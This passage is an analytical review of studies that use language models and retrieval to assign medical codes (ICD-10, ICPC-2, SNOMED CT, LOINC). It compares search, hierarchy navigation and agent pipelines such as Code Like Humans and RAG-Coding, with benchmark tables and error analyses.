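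An expression such as "chest pain" has four ICPC-2 codes, depending on whether the pain comes from the heart, the muscles, the airways or an unknown source. The benchmark accepts any of the four, although a doctor seeing the patient has to choose one. The reference answers also contain mistakes. For "uso de droga" (drug use), the coders accepted only one of two codes, one for problems with drug use and one for drug abuse. DeepSeek-R1 compared the two in its reasoning, which led the researchers to conclude that both should have been accepted.

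### From short phrases to hospital records

Kwan's test and the ICPC-2 benchmark both start from a phrase that someone has already isolated. Sarvari and colleagues started from hospital admissions, with a variant they call generation-assisted vector search. GPT-4.1 read the patient's data and listed every diagnosis it could identify, in as much detail as possible. The software then fetched the ten closest ICD-10 codes for each diagnosis and kept all ten. No model then chose among them, so the experiment covers only the first two steps of the method.

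The test used 958 admissions from MIMIC-IV, with 8,576 billed codes between them, or about nine per patient. For comparison, GPT-4.1 also predicted codes directly, without a search. The researchers report recall only:

| | Direct prediction | With vector search |
|---|---|---|
| Codes proposed | 131,329 | 136,920 |
| Recall, full code | 15.86% | 18.62% |
| Recall, broad category | 32.60% | 32.58% |

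The search found about 240 more of the full codes but made no difference for three-character categories. This makes sense because similar titles can help with details of type and severity but cannot supply a disease the model overlooked.

Recall of 19% is poor for a system that proposed about 143 codes per admission. Fewer than two of those codes matched a billed code, and the totals from Sarvari and colleagues give a match rate of only about 1% under either method. They declined to report precision because billing records omit many valid diagnoses. That is true, but a hospital coder would still have to read through all 143 codes.

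Recall was low partly because the records lacked clinical notes and examination findings. GPT-4.1 had to infer diagnoses that a coder would have read in the physician's own words, which made the task closer to diagnosis than to coding. The significance test (p < 0.001 for the full codes) treats the 8,576 codes as independent, although they are clustered within 958 patients, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. Some of the researchers developed Rhazes Clinician, the application for doctors that now includes the method.

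### Past visits as the index

The strongest evidence from real notes comes from a study by Klang, Tessler and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in September 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes*, the team gave physicians' notes from 500 emergency department visits to nine models, some of them small and open. Each model wrote a diagnosis in plain language. A search then matched it against diagnoses from more than a million past hospital records and returned the ten most similar, along with how often each had occurred. The model used these to choose its final description and code.

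Emergency physicians and two separate AI systems then judged the codes without knowing whether a clinician or a model had assigned them. All the models did better with the lookup than without it, and in many cases the judges rated the models' codes above those of the treating physicians. The small open models also did well. Mount Sinai's announcement includes no scores, so readers can't compare the size of the gain with the gains in the other three studies.

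Blind judging has an advantage over scoring against the code in the record, because the judges could prefer the model's answer. But the model was compared with physicians, who code emergency visits among many other duties, and the human judges were also physicians. A certified coder applying the official guidelines might have ranked some pairs differently.

The task was also narrow, covering only the primary diagnosis code for patients who went home from the emergency department. The system did not have to find secondary diagnoses or put codes in order, the parts of inpatient coding where a third factor enters the formula. Mount Sinai is now preparing a pilot in its health records.

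Klang's team built the index from past visits, whereas the other three groups searched published code lists or a thesaurus. Its search can therefore return only diagnoses that someone in the hospital system has used before. Mount Sinai uses only a fraction of the official code list in a year, so an index of past visits probably leaves out most of the list. The excluded codes are rare, so this seldom causes problems. But when a patient has a condition that no one there has coded, the right answer cannot appear on the shortlist.

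Second, the model saw how common each diagnosis was. In an invented example, a note mentions chest pain and little else, and the search returns R07.9 (chest pain, unspecified) with 40,000 past visits, R07.89 (other chest pain) with 9,000 and R07.2 (precordial pain, felt over the heart) with 400. A program that always chose the most common of the three would match the recorded code in 81% of such visits without reading the note. Some of what looks like better coding could therefore be knowledge of local base rates. The counts can also mislead the model. If the physician has written "precordial pain", the right code is R07.2, even though it is the least common of the three.

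Base rates are legitimate evidence, and experienced coders use them too. They matter for interpreting the result because they would not apply at a hospital with different patients or coding habits, which would need its own million records. An index of past visits also repeats physicians' shortcuts, such as choosing "unspecified" when the note supported a more precise code. Blind judging reduces this concern somewhat, since the judges had no reason to favor a code for being common. Running the same 500 notes with the same ten entries but without the counts would test the effect of the base rates more directly.

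## Why medical code systems are hard to search

The search that Puts and colleagues ran missed more than a third of the diagnosis codes, even with GPT-4 rewriting the queries. This is partly because publishers wrote the code lists for trained coders, who use an index, a hierarchy and a rule book together, while a similarity search compares one phrase with one title at a time.

### Clinical wording differs from official titles

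Physicians write "Hx of CVA" for a past stroke, but the title of the matching code, Z86.73, uses "history" and "cerebral infarction" instead. Motzfeldt and colleagues found that the phrases their system often missed included abbreviations like these and drug names.

Searching by drug name can miss the right code or return a wrong one. A patient "on warfarin" may need Z79.01, the code for long-term use of anticoagulants, but the code's title does not name the drug. An embedding model may still connect them because it has learned which drugs belong to which class. Such associations can also mislead it. A search for "insulin" will probably return diabetes codes because the terms are close in meaning, but Puts and colleagues point out that coders are not allowed to infer diabetes from insulin, since physicians also prescribe it for other conditions.

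Some code titles are so broad that similarity search rarely finds them. Puts and colleagues give the example of "lower limb weakness", which has to be coded under a title like "Other malaise".

One remedy is to rewrite the query, as Puts and colleagues did, and another is to add clinical wording to the index. In *CoLa-ICD* (2026), a language model writes three lists for each ICD code: abbreviations that physicians use, short everyday phrases, and longer definitions. The model is prompted to omit highly ambiguous abbreviations. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. The ICPC-2 search engine that de Almeida and colleagues tested already had this kind of index.

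The choice of embedding model also matters, and a medical one is not necessarily better. *H-DDx* (2025), a framework for scoring lists of possible diagnoses, compares models that match free-text diagnoses to ICD-10 names. OpenAI's general-purpose text-embedding-3-large ranked the right name first 71% of the time and in the top 15 results 99% of the time. BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical papers, did so 47% and 75% of the time. BioBERT was trained to fill in missing words, not to place similar phrases close together, which helps explain its lower scores. The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 100 diagnoses.

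### The same word leads to several chapters

Sepsis is the clearest example. The code for anthrax sepsis, A22.7, is in the chapter on infectious diseases, while the code for sepsis following a procedure, T81.44, is in the chapter on injuries and complications of care. All 39 occurrences that Motzfeldt and colleagues counted look relevant to a search for "sepsis", and the word alone gives no reason to choose one over another.

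The facts that determine the code are elsewhere in the record, sometimes pages away. Suppose a patient develops sepsis three days after bowel surgery, and a blood culture grows the bacterium Klebsiella. Mentioning the surgery in a query shifts the results toward T81.44, while mentioning Klebsiella shifts them toward the infectious disease codes. The coder needs both T81.44 and a code for the organism. A single query containing both facts blurs them, as a search with a whole note does, and may rank neither code near the top.

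In the alphabetical index, by contrast, the coder narrows the choice in steps. In an example from Puts and colleagues, "cirrhosis" leads to "liver", then "alcoholic", and then K70.30. At each step the coder goes back to the record with a narrower question. A single similarity search doesn't allow this, so whoever writes the query has to know in advance which details will matter.

### Neighboring codes differ by one detail

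The titles of A23.0 and A23.2 are "Brucellosis due to Brucella melitensis" and "Brucellosis due to Brucella suis". They differ by one word, so their vectors are close together, and a model trained to recognize broadly similar sentences has little reason to separate them. Rey-Blanco and Cruz (2026), in *Small data but Specific*, measured the effect on 3,664 phrases from CodiEsp, a set of Spanish case reports that professionals coded by hand. They compared ready-made embedding models with two models of their own:

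| Search method | Right category first | Right full code first | Right full code in first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, general-purpose | 37.1% | 22.5% | 45.4% |
| S-BioBERT, English biomedical | 31.4% | 19.3% | 41.0% |
| Embedding model trained for the task | 61.7% | 35.9% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus a trained reranker | 82.3% | 70.9% | 81.3% |

The trained embedding model ranked the right three-character category first for 62% of phrases but the right full code first for only 36%. For about a quarter of phrases, its top result was in the right category but was the wrong code.

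To train the embedding model, Rey-Blanco and Cruz had Google's Gemini write about 19,500 examples in six languages. Each example paired a clinical phrase with correct paraphrases and with wrong answers, some of them close neighbors from the same ICD chapter. The reranker scores the phrase and one candidate title together, so it can detect a one-word difference, whereas an embedding model compresses each text into a vector separately.

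The reranker's 70.9% is probably too high, because its training material came from CodiEsp. On a second Spanish set of 1,224 disease mentions that it had not trained on, it raised the share of correct first results from 60.3% to 77.6%. That gain of 17 points is still large, but smaller than the 35 points on CodiEsp. Both researchers work at TietAI, the company that built the system.

A language model can also compare similar codes. Yuan and colleagues had a model propose codes, looked up each code's neighbors in the tabular list and the alphabetical index, and asked a model to choose again based on the codes' descriptions. In one case, this changed M25.561 (pain in the right knee) to M25.562 (pain in the left knee), which matched the note.

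The second look raised the F1 of Claude 3 Haiku from 41.6 to 47.2, but the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.6 before it and 55.5 after. Choosing perfectly among the neighbors would have raised Sonnet's score to 66.4, a gain of about 11 points. In a separate test in which the right code was always among the options, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it 82% of the time. By a rough calculation, a check with that accuracy would recover about 9 of the 11 points but lose about 10 by replacing codes that were already right, which may explain why the older Sonnet did not improve. The more accurate the first draft, the more accurate the checker has to be to avoid lowering the score.

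A search can't determine the right code if the physician left out a detail it depends on, such as which knee hurt. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a system that asks the clinician for the missing detail. A model reviews the draft codes and writes the single question that would most improve them, for instance about the side, stage or type of a disease. Under its prompt, the model must not mention any code, so the question stays on clinical facts, and must ask nothing if no question would help.

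### Codes depend on other codes

When a note lists both hypertension and chronic kidney disease, a search for "hypertension" returns the wrong code, I10 (essential hypertension), as a nearly perfect match. ICD-10-CM combines the two conditions, so the coder reports I12.9 (hypertensive chronic kidney disease), or a neighboring code if the kidney disease is advanced. The coder also adds a code for the stage of the kidney disease. Gan and colleagues found that replacing I10 with I12.9 was among the most valuable corrections their system made.

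Cosine similarity can't apply such a rule because it compares only one phrase with one title, and whether I10 is right depends on what else the patient has. The same is true of E11.65, which combines type 2 diabetes and high blood sugar, and of R26.2, difficulty walking, which Yuan and colleagues' models wrongly added for a patient whose slipped disc explained the symptom. Cosine similarity also can't apply Excludes1 notes. The codes on either side of a note often have similar titles, so a search tends to return both.

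*Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) reports that its system, which checks proposed codes against a knowledge base, does not yet meet the requirements for combination codes, "code first" notes and the choice of a principal diagnosis. The most thorough remedy is to store the notes as links between codes and retrieve them with the candidate codes, as Gan and colleagues did with a knowledge graph of the tabular list.

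### Codes change every year

Replacing the code list is easy. The system in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) reads its codes from a plain text file in the format the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes, so a hospital can put in a new edition or another country's list.

The language model that writes the queries was trained on older editions, though. Until October 2026, one code covered plantar fasciitis in either foot. A model trained before then may not specify the foot in its description, which leaves the search no basis for choosing among the three new codes.

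Coding rules also change, and an updated list of code titles does not include them. When Gan and colleagues' coder recoded the MDACE test records under 2025 rules, agreement with the earlier codes was 0.67 for diagnoses and 0.41 for procedures on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement on procedures to a requirement that an operative note explicitly support each code. It is unclear how much of the disagreement on diagnoses comes from new rules, because the original MDACE coders, working under one set of rules, had an agreement of only 0.53 with each other before they resolved their differences.

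### Where one search system lost its accuracy

Puts and colleagues built a complete system for coding the CodiEsp reports and measured how much accuracy was lost at each step. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small, older language model, to find lead terms, the words a coder would look up in the alphabetical index. GPT-4 then expanded each lead term into the full phrase that supports a code and rewrote the phrase as a code description. A similarity search fetched 50 codes for each description, and GPT-4 chose one.

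Finding lead terms worked, with an F1 of 0.80. GPT-4 produced the labels for that score and one of the researchers reviewed them, so the score measures agreement with those labels, not with professional coders. The rest of the system did much worse. Each score in the table shows what the system would have achieved if every later step had been perfect. The first score in the table is slightly above 0.80 because the official CodiEsp scoring tolerates small differences in where a phrase begins and ends.

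| After this step | F1 | Share of the previous score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the lead terms | 0.824 | |
| Expanding them into full phrases | 0.509 | 62% |
| Writing descriptions and searching | 0.378 | 74% |
| Choosing a code | 0.305 | 81% |

This CodiEsp task requires a system to mark the words that justify each code. The largest loss came before any search, when GPT-4 often marked the wrong words. The best earlier system scored 0.633.

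The search lowered F1 more for procedures, from 0.743 to 0.246, than for diagnoses, from 0.781 to 0.597. More than half of the procedure codes in the test reports, 602 of 1,112, have only four of the seven characters. These partial codes have no official description, so the index had no text for the search to match. The final score of 0.305 therefore understates how well the method would work on complete codes. Scored on codes alone, without the supporting words, the system reached 0.457 for diagnoses, far below the 0.687 of the best system trained on CodiEsp. Puts and colleagues recommend searching the alphabetical index in several steps and adding the coding guidelines.

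### Walking down the hierarchy

A system can also follow the branches of the code tree instead of using similarity search. Boyle, Kascenas and colleagues (2023), in *Automated clinical coding using off-the-shelf large language models*, gave GPT-4 a case report and the chapter titles of ICD-10-CM, and asked which chapters were relevant. The software opened those chapters, showed the model the headings inside, and repeated the question until it reached complete codes. GPT-4 only had to judge descriptions, so it did not need to remember any codes. For a patient with a cold, the path runs from respiratory diseases through acute upper respiratory infections to J00, acute nasopharyngitis.

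On 250 CodiEsp reports translated into English, this tree search found 33% of the reference codes, but only 9% of the codes it returned were correct. Its micro-F1 was 0.138 in the results table (0.157 in the abstract), lower than the 0.193 GPT-4 scored when asked for codes directly. Tree search had the higher macro-F1, at 0.225 against 0.195.

In Boyle and colleagues' method, which searches the code hierarchy one level at a time, GPT-4 picked 84% of the right chapters, 50% of the right blocks (groups of related categories) and 40% of the right categories. Errors accumulate because the method cannot return to a branch it has passed over. A model that chose the right branch 90% of the time at each level would reach the right code five levels down in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵). Following extra branches also adds wrong codes. For one report, GPT-4 returned both B27.80 and B27.89, the codes for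 mononucleosis without and with complications, respectively.

ICD-10 headings sometimes give little indication of the codes beneath them. *Searching Clinical Data Using Generative AI* (2025) lists inconsistent wording between parent and child codes among the obstacles to searching ICD-10. Under R07, pain in throat and chest, R07.0 narrows the heading to "pain in throat", while R07.2 switches to "precordial pain". To code a feverish patient's sepsis as T81.44, a model has to open a chapter titled "Injury, poisoning and certain other consequences of external causes".

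Tree search improved only a little with a newer model. Gan and colleagues reran it on the MDACE hospital records with GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting and got a micro-F1 of 0.22, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for four other models. MedCodER, which extracts diagnoses from the note and matches them to code descriptions by similarity, reached 0.40 with GPT-5 on the same records. Its macro-F1 was also higher, at 0.20 against 0.09, so tree search's advantage on rare codes did not hold against similarity-based lookup.

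### Combining search with navigation

Tree search fails when a heading doesn't indicate what lies below it, and similarity search fails when the query lacks the fact that determines the code. *Travel on the ICD Tree* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods in a system called ToT-ICD. A language model acts as an agent with five tools, which let it list the entries below its current position, move down to one of them, check the position against the record, go back up to a higher level, or finish with a complete code. When the agent enters a branch, the software also shows it coding rules for that branch.

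The search is part of the listing tool. The agent supplies a short clinical description, and the software finds the 40 most similar codes within the current branch. It then lists only the entries that lead to those codes and shows the three closest complete codes as a preview of the levels below.

In one of the researchers' examples, a patient's discharge diagnosis was a polyp in the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. The agent started in the chapter on digestive diseases, where polyps have a code. The pathology report described an adenoma, which ICD-10 classes as a benign tumor, so the agent went back to the top and followed the chapter on neoplasms to D13.2. In another example, the amniotic fluid contained meconium (a newborn's first stool), graded III for severity. An agent without the preview chose the branch for labor complications, where no code records the grade. With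 the preview, the agent could see a code for grade III in a different branch.

Xu and colleagues tested four methods on 560 Chinese hospital records covering 434 common diseases. Each method had to give the primary diagnosis as a full code from China's more detailed version of ICD-10. The table shows the percentage of records that each method coded correctly with four of the seven models.

| Model | Similarity search alone | Search, then model chooses from 40 | Navigation alone | ToT-ICD |
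|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.6 | 40.0 | 39.5 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.5 | 36.1 | 34.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.0 | 36.9 | 26.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.9 | 33.8 | 19.5 | 29.8 |

Navigation alone was no better than a shortlist for the strong models and much worse for the small ones, which took wrong branches in the tree. Adding search to navigation raised the two strongest models' scores by 4 to 6 points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, ToT-ICD led the shortlist by 21 of 560 records in a single run. It used 18 steps and about 408,000 tokens per record, compared with two steps and 32,000 tokens for the shortlist.

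The shortlist's errors fit the formula from the previous section. The right code was missing from the 40 results for 188 of the 560 records, so recall at 40 was 66%. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the right code for 224 of the other 372 records, or 60%, and 0.66 × 0.60 gives the 40% accuracy in the table. Lengthening the list to 50 results lowered accuracy to 37.4%.

The choice of records probably favored navigation. Xu and colleagues prioritized records in which the patient's history and the final diagnosis shared relatively few words, where matching by wording does worst. The gap may be smaller on ordinary records, where a physician has written the diagnosis plainly. In about half of the errors under either method, the model had chosen the wrong disease as the main reason for the stay, which a longer list of codes or a better path through them would not correct.

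### SNOMED CT and LOINC

Other code systems present the same difficulties, though recent studies have measured them less. Health record software uses the terminology SNOMED CT to store findings, diagnoses and procedures as coded concepts. Linking a phrase to one of these concepts also requires searching for candidates and then using context to choose among them. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), the prompt contains the whole clinical note and candidates for each phrase, and the model may answer with a row of zeros if none fits. De Almeida and colleagues gave their models a similar option, which the models rarely used.

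Some phrases have no equivalent entry, a problem that *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (2025) addresses for SNOMED CT. The best available match is then a broader concept in the hierarchy, whose name may share few words with the phrase. Training a search model to handle such phrases requires examples, but expert-labeled notes are scarce. *SNO-PI* (2026) uses pre-trained models and curated terminology to make up for this shortage.

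A LOINC search can fail because the phrase belongs to another code system. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records, uses software without a language model to match laboratory findings to LOINC. The software found a code for only 1,009 of 3,488 findings (28.9%). Most of the rest were conclusions that a physician draws from several results, such as "anion-gap metabolic acidosis". LOINC has codes for the measurements, but the conclusion is a SNOMED CT concept. A similarity search over LOINC would still return the nearest entries for such a phrase, and all of them would be wrong.

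Many laboratories use their own codes, which gives hospitals another matching problem. *Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data* (2025) reports on matching the US Department of Veterans Affairs' local laboratory codes to LOINC by cosine similarity, including how the quality of the local descriptions affects accuracy. If the local label for a drug test omits the analytical method, the search cannot choose between LOINC codes that differ only in method, and someone has to ask the laboratory.

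## Agents that follow a human coder's steps

Human coders use the alphabetical index, the tabular list and the guidelines together, and several research groups have built systems that do the same. Code Like Humans, from Motzfeldt and colleagues at the Danish company Corti and two Copenhagen universities, follows a routine from Britain's National Health Service of analyzing the note, locating each term in the index, assigning a code and verifying the result. RAG-Coding, from Gan and colleagues at Oracle Health, has a model write codes from memory and uses the official documents only to check them. RAG-Coding scored higher on the same hospital records, which is some evidence against the idea that models do better by looking codes up first.

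### Code Like Humans, from note to codes

In the earlier example of the patient who develops sepsis after bowel surgery, the first step is the evidence extractor, in which a language model reads the whole note and copies out every phrase that might justify a code, including "septic". Software then converts each phrase to a vector and fetches the ten closest entries in the alphabetical index.

The index navigator is the same model, now prompted with one phrase and its ten entries, and it picks the entries that fit. The prompt leaves out the rest of the note, so the model can't tell from "septic" alone that the patient had surgery, and it makes sense to keep several entries. Each one leads to a candidate code, such as A41.9 for sepsis from an unspecified organism or T81.44 for sepsis following a procedure.

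In the tabular validator, the model sees the full note again. The software groups the candidate codes, usually by chapter, and sends each group to the model with that chapter's guidelines, which average about three pages. The model picks at most one code from each group. Finally, in the code reconciler, the model gets all the surviving codes at once, with their notes from the tabular list, so it can drop one of any two codes that an Excludes1 note says not to report together. In this step, the model is prompted to favor precision over recall.

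In this design, the system makes one call to extract phrases, one for each phrase, one for each group of codes and one to reconcile them, so a note with a dozen conditions needs at least 15 calls.

The researchers tested the four-step routine by running a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the MDACE records with and without it, limiting answers to the roughly 1,000 codes that occur there. The model had a micro-F1 of 0.28 with the whole list of codes in one prompt and 0.38 with the four steps. Using the same steps, a 235-billion-parameter model scored 0.43 and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.27. The best version got the complete set of codes right for only about 2% of records.

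### Where the right codes go missing

The table follows the 235-billion-parameter version through its steps. The last column is a rough calculation from recall and precision.

| After this step | Recall | Precision | Codes on the list per 100 reference codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence extractor and index search | 0.62 | 0.06 | about 1,000 |
| Index navigator | 0.53 | 0.27 | about 200 |
| Tabular validator | 0.47 | 0.34 | about 140 |
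| Code reconciler | 0.47 | 0.40 | about 120 |

Between the search and the final answer, the model discards nearly 900 wrong codes and 15 correct ones. The reconciler removes about 20 wrong codes with no measurable loss. Most of the reference codes that the system fails to report, 38 of 53, are lost earlier and never reach the list.

Those 38 could be missing because the model copied the wrong phrases or because the search failed on the right ones. To separate the two causes, Motzfeldt and colleagues searched with the phrases that MDACE's professional coders had marked as evidence. The first ten results contained the right index entry 75% of the time, compared with 54% for the model's own phrases. So the search misses a quarter of the codes even with ideal queries, and the model's choice of phrases lowers the rate by another 21 points. With 100 results, the model's phrases reached 68%, still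 less than the coders' phrases reached with ten.

The cause varies by chapter. For tumors, injuries and poisonings, and external causes of injury (such as falls), the search did badly even with the coders' phrases. For mental disorders, eye diseases and the Z codes, which record a patient's history and circumstances, the coders' phrases worked, but the model had often not copied them. It missed "depression", "anxiety", "quit smoking" and "DNR" (do not resuscitate), most of which would look like background to someone reading for the main illness. A better embedding model might help with tumors, but it can't help with phrases that were never searched.

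### The effect of longer candidate lists

Motzfeldt and colleagues also tested the last two steps, the validator and the reconciler, without any search. They gave the model a note's reference codes mixed with wrong codes whose titles were the most similar to the reference codes' titles. Scores were nearly perfect with no wrong codes, but both steps got worse as the number of wrong codes per reference code grew. It is unclear which step was less affected, because the researchers name the validator in their text and the reconciler in the graph's caption.

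The decline was smaller when the validator had more information about each candidate. It did worst with code numbers alone, better with short titles, and best when the chapter guidelines were added. The guidelines helped most when the list was long. The model also did better when it could reason before answering than when the software made it choose immediately, and this difference grew with the length of the list.

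A hospital can't limit a coder to 1,000 codes. When the 70-billion-parameter version could choose from all 70,000 codes, its micro-F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.32. That loss is small for 70 times as many options, probably because the index search narrows them to ten entries per phrase in either case. Macro-F1 fell much further, from 0.24 to 0.14. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, since each wrong code from outside the original 1,000 can add another zero to the average.

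Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symphony for Medical Coding* that short code lists also hide mistakes. ICD-10-CM has many diabetes codes, which differ by type and complication. If a test's list includes only one or two of them, a system can't lose points for confusing the others.

### RAG-Coding: codes from memory, then two checks

RAG-Coding also has four steps, which are easiest to follow with an example. A note that lists both hypertension and chronic kidney disease needs the code I12.9 instead of I10.

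In the first step, the model reads the note and writes codes from memory, supporting each with an exact quotation. The software finds the two most similar notes in the MDACE training set and adds them to the prompt, with their reference codes, as worked examples. For the hypertensive patient, the model writes I10 and quotes the diagnosis.

Next, the software looks up I10 in a knowledge graph that Gan and colleagues built from the tabular list. Each code and each instructional note is a point in the graph, and the links record which category a code belongs to, which terms it includes, which codes exclude each other and which have to go together. The software retrieves the proposed codes, the categories above them and the attached notes, and the model reviews its proposals against this excerpt. I10 passes because its title doesn't conflict with the clinical note, and the excerpt may not include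 I12.9 because it is built around the proposed codes.

Next, the model reads the guidelines' table of contents, chooses the sections that concern each code, and condenses them into bullet points about that code alone. For I10, the bullet points include the rule on kidney disease. Code Like Humans, by contrast, puts whole chapters of guidelines into its prompts. Finally, the model checks the note and the codes against the bullet points and keeps, removes or replaces each code. Here it replaces I10 with I12.9.

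Gan and colleagues measured the contribution of the steps on the MDACE test records, using GPT-4.1:

| Steps included | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes from memory, with two examples | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Plus the knowledge graph check | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Plus the guideline check | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Only precision improved. Recall finished at its starting level, so the official documents helped the system remove wrong codes but hardly helped it find missing ones.

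To test whether any review would have worked as well, the researchers had GPT-4.1 review its own codes without the documents. Micro-F1 stayed at 0.41 after one review and after a second.

One correction suggests why. A note documented sepsis from the bacterium Klebsiella, but the model had coded it as A41.53, the code for sepsis from a different bacterium, Serratia. A model that misremembers what A41.53 means will probably misremember it again on review, but the conflict is obvious when the model can read the code's official title.

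### What the checks got right and wrong

The researchers reviewed the system's changes to 20 randomly chosen records. The system proposed an average of 8.6 codes per record, compared with 8.0 in the reference. Symptom codes were nearly all wrong (23 wrong, 1 right) because the note already gave a diagnosis that explained the symptom. Injury codes were also mostly wrong (17 wrong, 2 right). The system most often missed Z codes and codes for circulatory diseases.

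The knowledge graph check removed 43 codes, and 39 of those removals were right:

- 13 were symptoms that another code already covered
- 13 had the wrong detail, such as an arm clot coded as a leg clot
- 8 had titles that contradicted the note
- 5 were diagnoses that no physician had written down, such as anemia inferred from a hemoglobin value

The four wrong removals were all long-standing conditions that the note mentioned only briefly: nicotine dependence, type 2 diabetes, depression and osteoarthritis.

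A removal counts as right if the code is absent from the reference codes. About 27% of the proposed codes in this sample were correct, so random removals would have been right about 73% of the time. The check's removals were right 91% of the time, which is better than random but less impressive than it looks without that baseline.

This step also added no codes. When it removed the clot code for the wrong limb, it did not add the correct one. A near miss like this counts as both a false positive and a false negative, and the removal eliminated only the false positive, which explains why precision rose while recall did not.

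The guideline check made 31 changes. It removed 19 codes, 17 of them correctly, and correctly replaced two others. One replacement changed I10 to I12.9, and the other changed unspecified atrial fibrillation to the intermittent form described in the note.

Only 2 of the 10 codes the model added were correct. Both followed the explicit rule that severe sepsis requires one code for the infection and another for its severity. In six of the eight wrong additions, the model took the advice to prefer specific codes as permission to add a detail that the note did not support. In another, it added a code for a missing kidney to the record of a patient with a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined. The relevant guideline was available every time, so the model misapplied the rules. If the system could only remove and replace codes, it would have avoided the eight errors in these records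 but missed the two correct codes.

With GPT-4.1, RAG-Coding used about 113,000 tokens and cost $0.25 per hospital stay, with an average of two notes per stay. Summarizing the guidelines accounted for 68% of the cost. A hospital can store those summaries and reuse them until the rules change, which would reduce the cost to about $0.08 per stay.

### Was the search necessary?

Gan and colleagues considered adding a code search to the first step, where the quotation from the note that comes with each proposed code could serve as a query. They decided against it because, in preliminary tests, the search mostly returned codes that the model had already proposed. It added little recall and many irrelevant codes. They give no figures for this, but their comparison of RAG-Coding with Code Like Humans is consistent with it. They ran both systems on the MDACE test records with the same five models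 and allowed any of the 70,000 codes.

| Model | Code Like Humans: precision | Recall | Micro-F1 | RAG-Coding: precision | Recall | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning setting | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

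RAG-Coding has higher precision than Code Like Humans with every model. Searching the index gives higher recall than relying on the model's memory with Qwen3 and DeepSeek, about the same recall with GPT-4o, and lower recall with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The recall of Code Like Humans changes little from model to model, as expected if the search limits which codes it can find, while RAG-Coding's rises from 0.39 to 0.66. Models that know more codes gain less from a search that runs before they answer.

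In the ablation, GPT-4.1's first draft had a micro-F1 of 0.41 before any check, while all four steps of Code Like Humans with the same model reached 0.40.

This comparison favors RAG-Coding because it gets two worked examples from the same hospital as the test records, while Code Like Humans gets none. On a separate set of MDACE records, the examples raised the first draft's micro-F1 from 0.38 to 0.44 by improving its precision. Part of RAG-Coding's lead over Code Like Humans therefore probably comes from the examples, though a hospital with its own archive of coded notes could supply them too. The test set is also small, at 61 hospital stays, and scores for the same system varied by up to about 0.03 between runs.

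KREL is the strongest evidence on the other side. Chen and colleagues designed it to search the complete code list. GPT-4o rewrites each condition in the note as a query, turning "CKD stage 3b" into "Chronic kidney disease stage 3b". The software then works down the code hierarchy, keeping up to 200 branches open at once, so an early mistake does less harm than in Boyle and colleagues' tree search. A second model reranks the results and keeps at most 50 codes per note. GPT-4o then chooses the final codes using the note, the code descriptions and the relevant rules.

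On MDACE discharge summaries, the three stages trade recall for precision:

| Stage | Codes per note | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 467 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Reranking | 49 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Final check | 10 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Search greatly improved recall in a study by Chen and colleagues. GPT-4o found 25% of the reference codes when asked for them directly, while KREL, which uses search, found 53%. Micro-F1 was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for KREL.

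The two studies started from different first drafts. Gan and colleagues' draft already had a recall of 0.54, helped by the examples and by a prompt that asked for every relevant code, and they combined the answers from all the notes in a hospital stay. Chen and colleagues used only discharge summaries, and their simple prompt produced about six codes per note when the reference had nearly nine, so search had much more to add. A direct test would run one checker on the same notes with the model's own draft, with the search results, and with both.

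The quality of the queries also matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's rewritten queries with terms picked out by a standard medical text tool, KREL's recall fell from 0.53 to 0.19. The route through the hierarchy mattered far less. A plain similarity search with about the same number of candidates lowered recall from 0.73 to 0.71 and the final micro-F1 by 0.03.

Both studies found checking useful. Without its final check, KREL's precision was 0.11 and its micro-F1 was 0.19. Removing only the coding rules from the check lowered micro-F1 by just 0.02, because few codes depend on them. Chen and colleagues counted 30 of the 541 reference codes as governed by explicit rules about pairs or combinations of codes. KREL got 20 of those 30 right, while Code Like Humans got 3. The rules help with codes like I12.9, but a check mostly involves comparing each candidate code's description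 with the note.

The results of rerunning a system can depend heavily on the setup. Chen and colleagues measured a recall of 0.23 and a micro-F1 of 0.29 for Code Like Humans with GPT-4o. Gan and colleagues got 0.47 and 0.36 with the same system and model on the same 61 hospital stays. The choice of notes may account for much of the difference. Whatever the cause, a lead of a few points over another system is weak evidence when the builders of the leading system did the rerun.

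### Letting the model choose its next step

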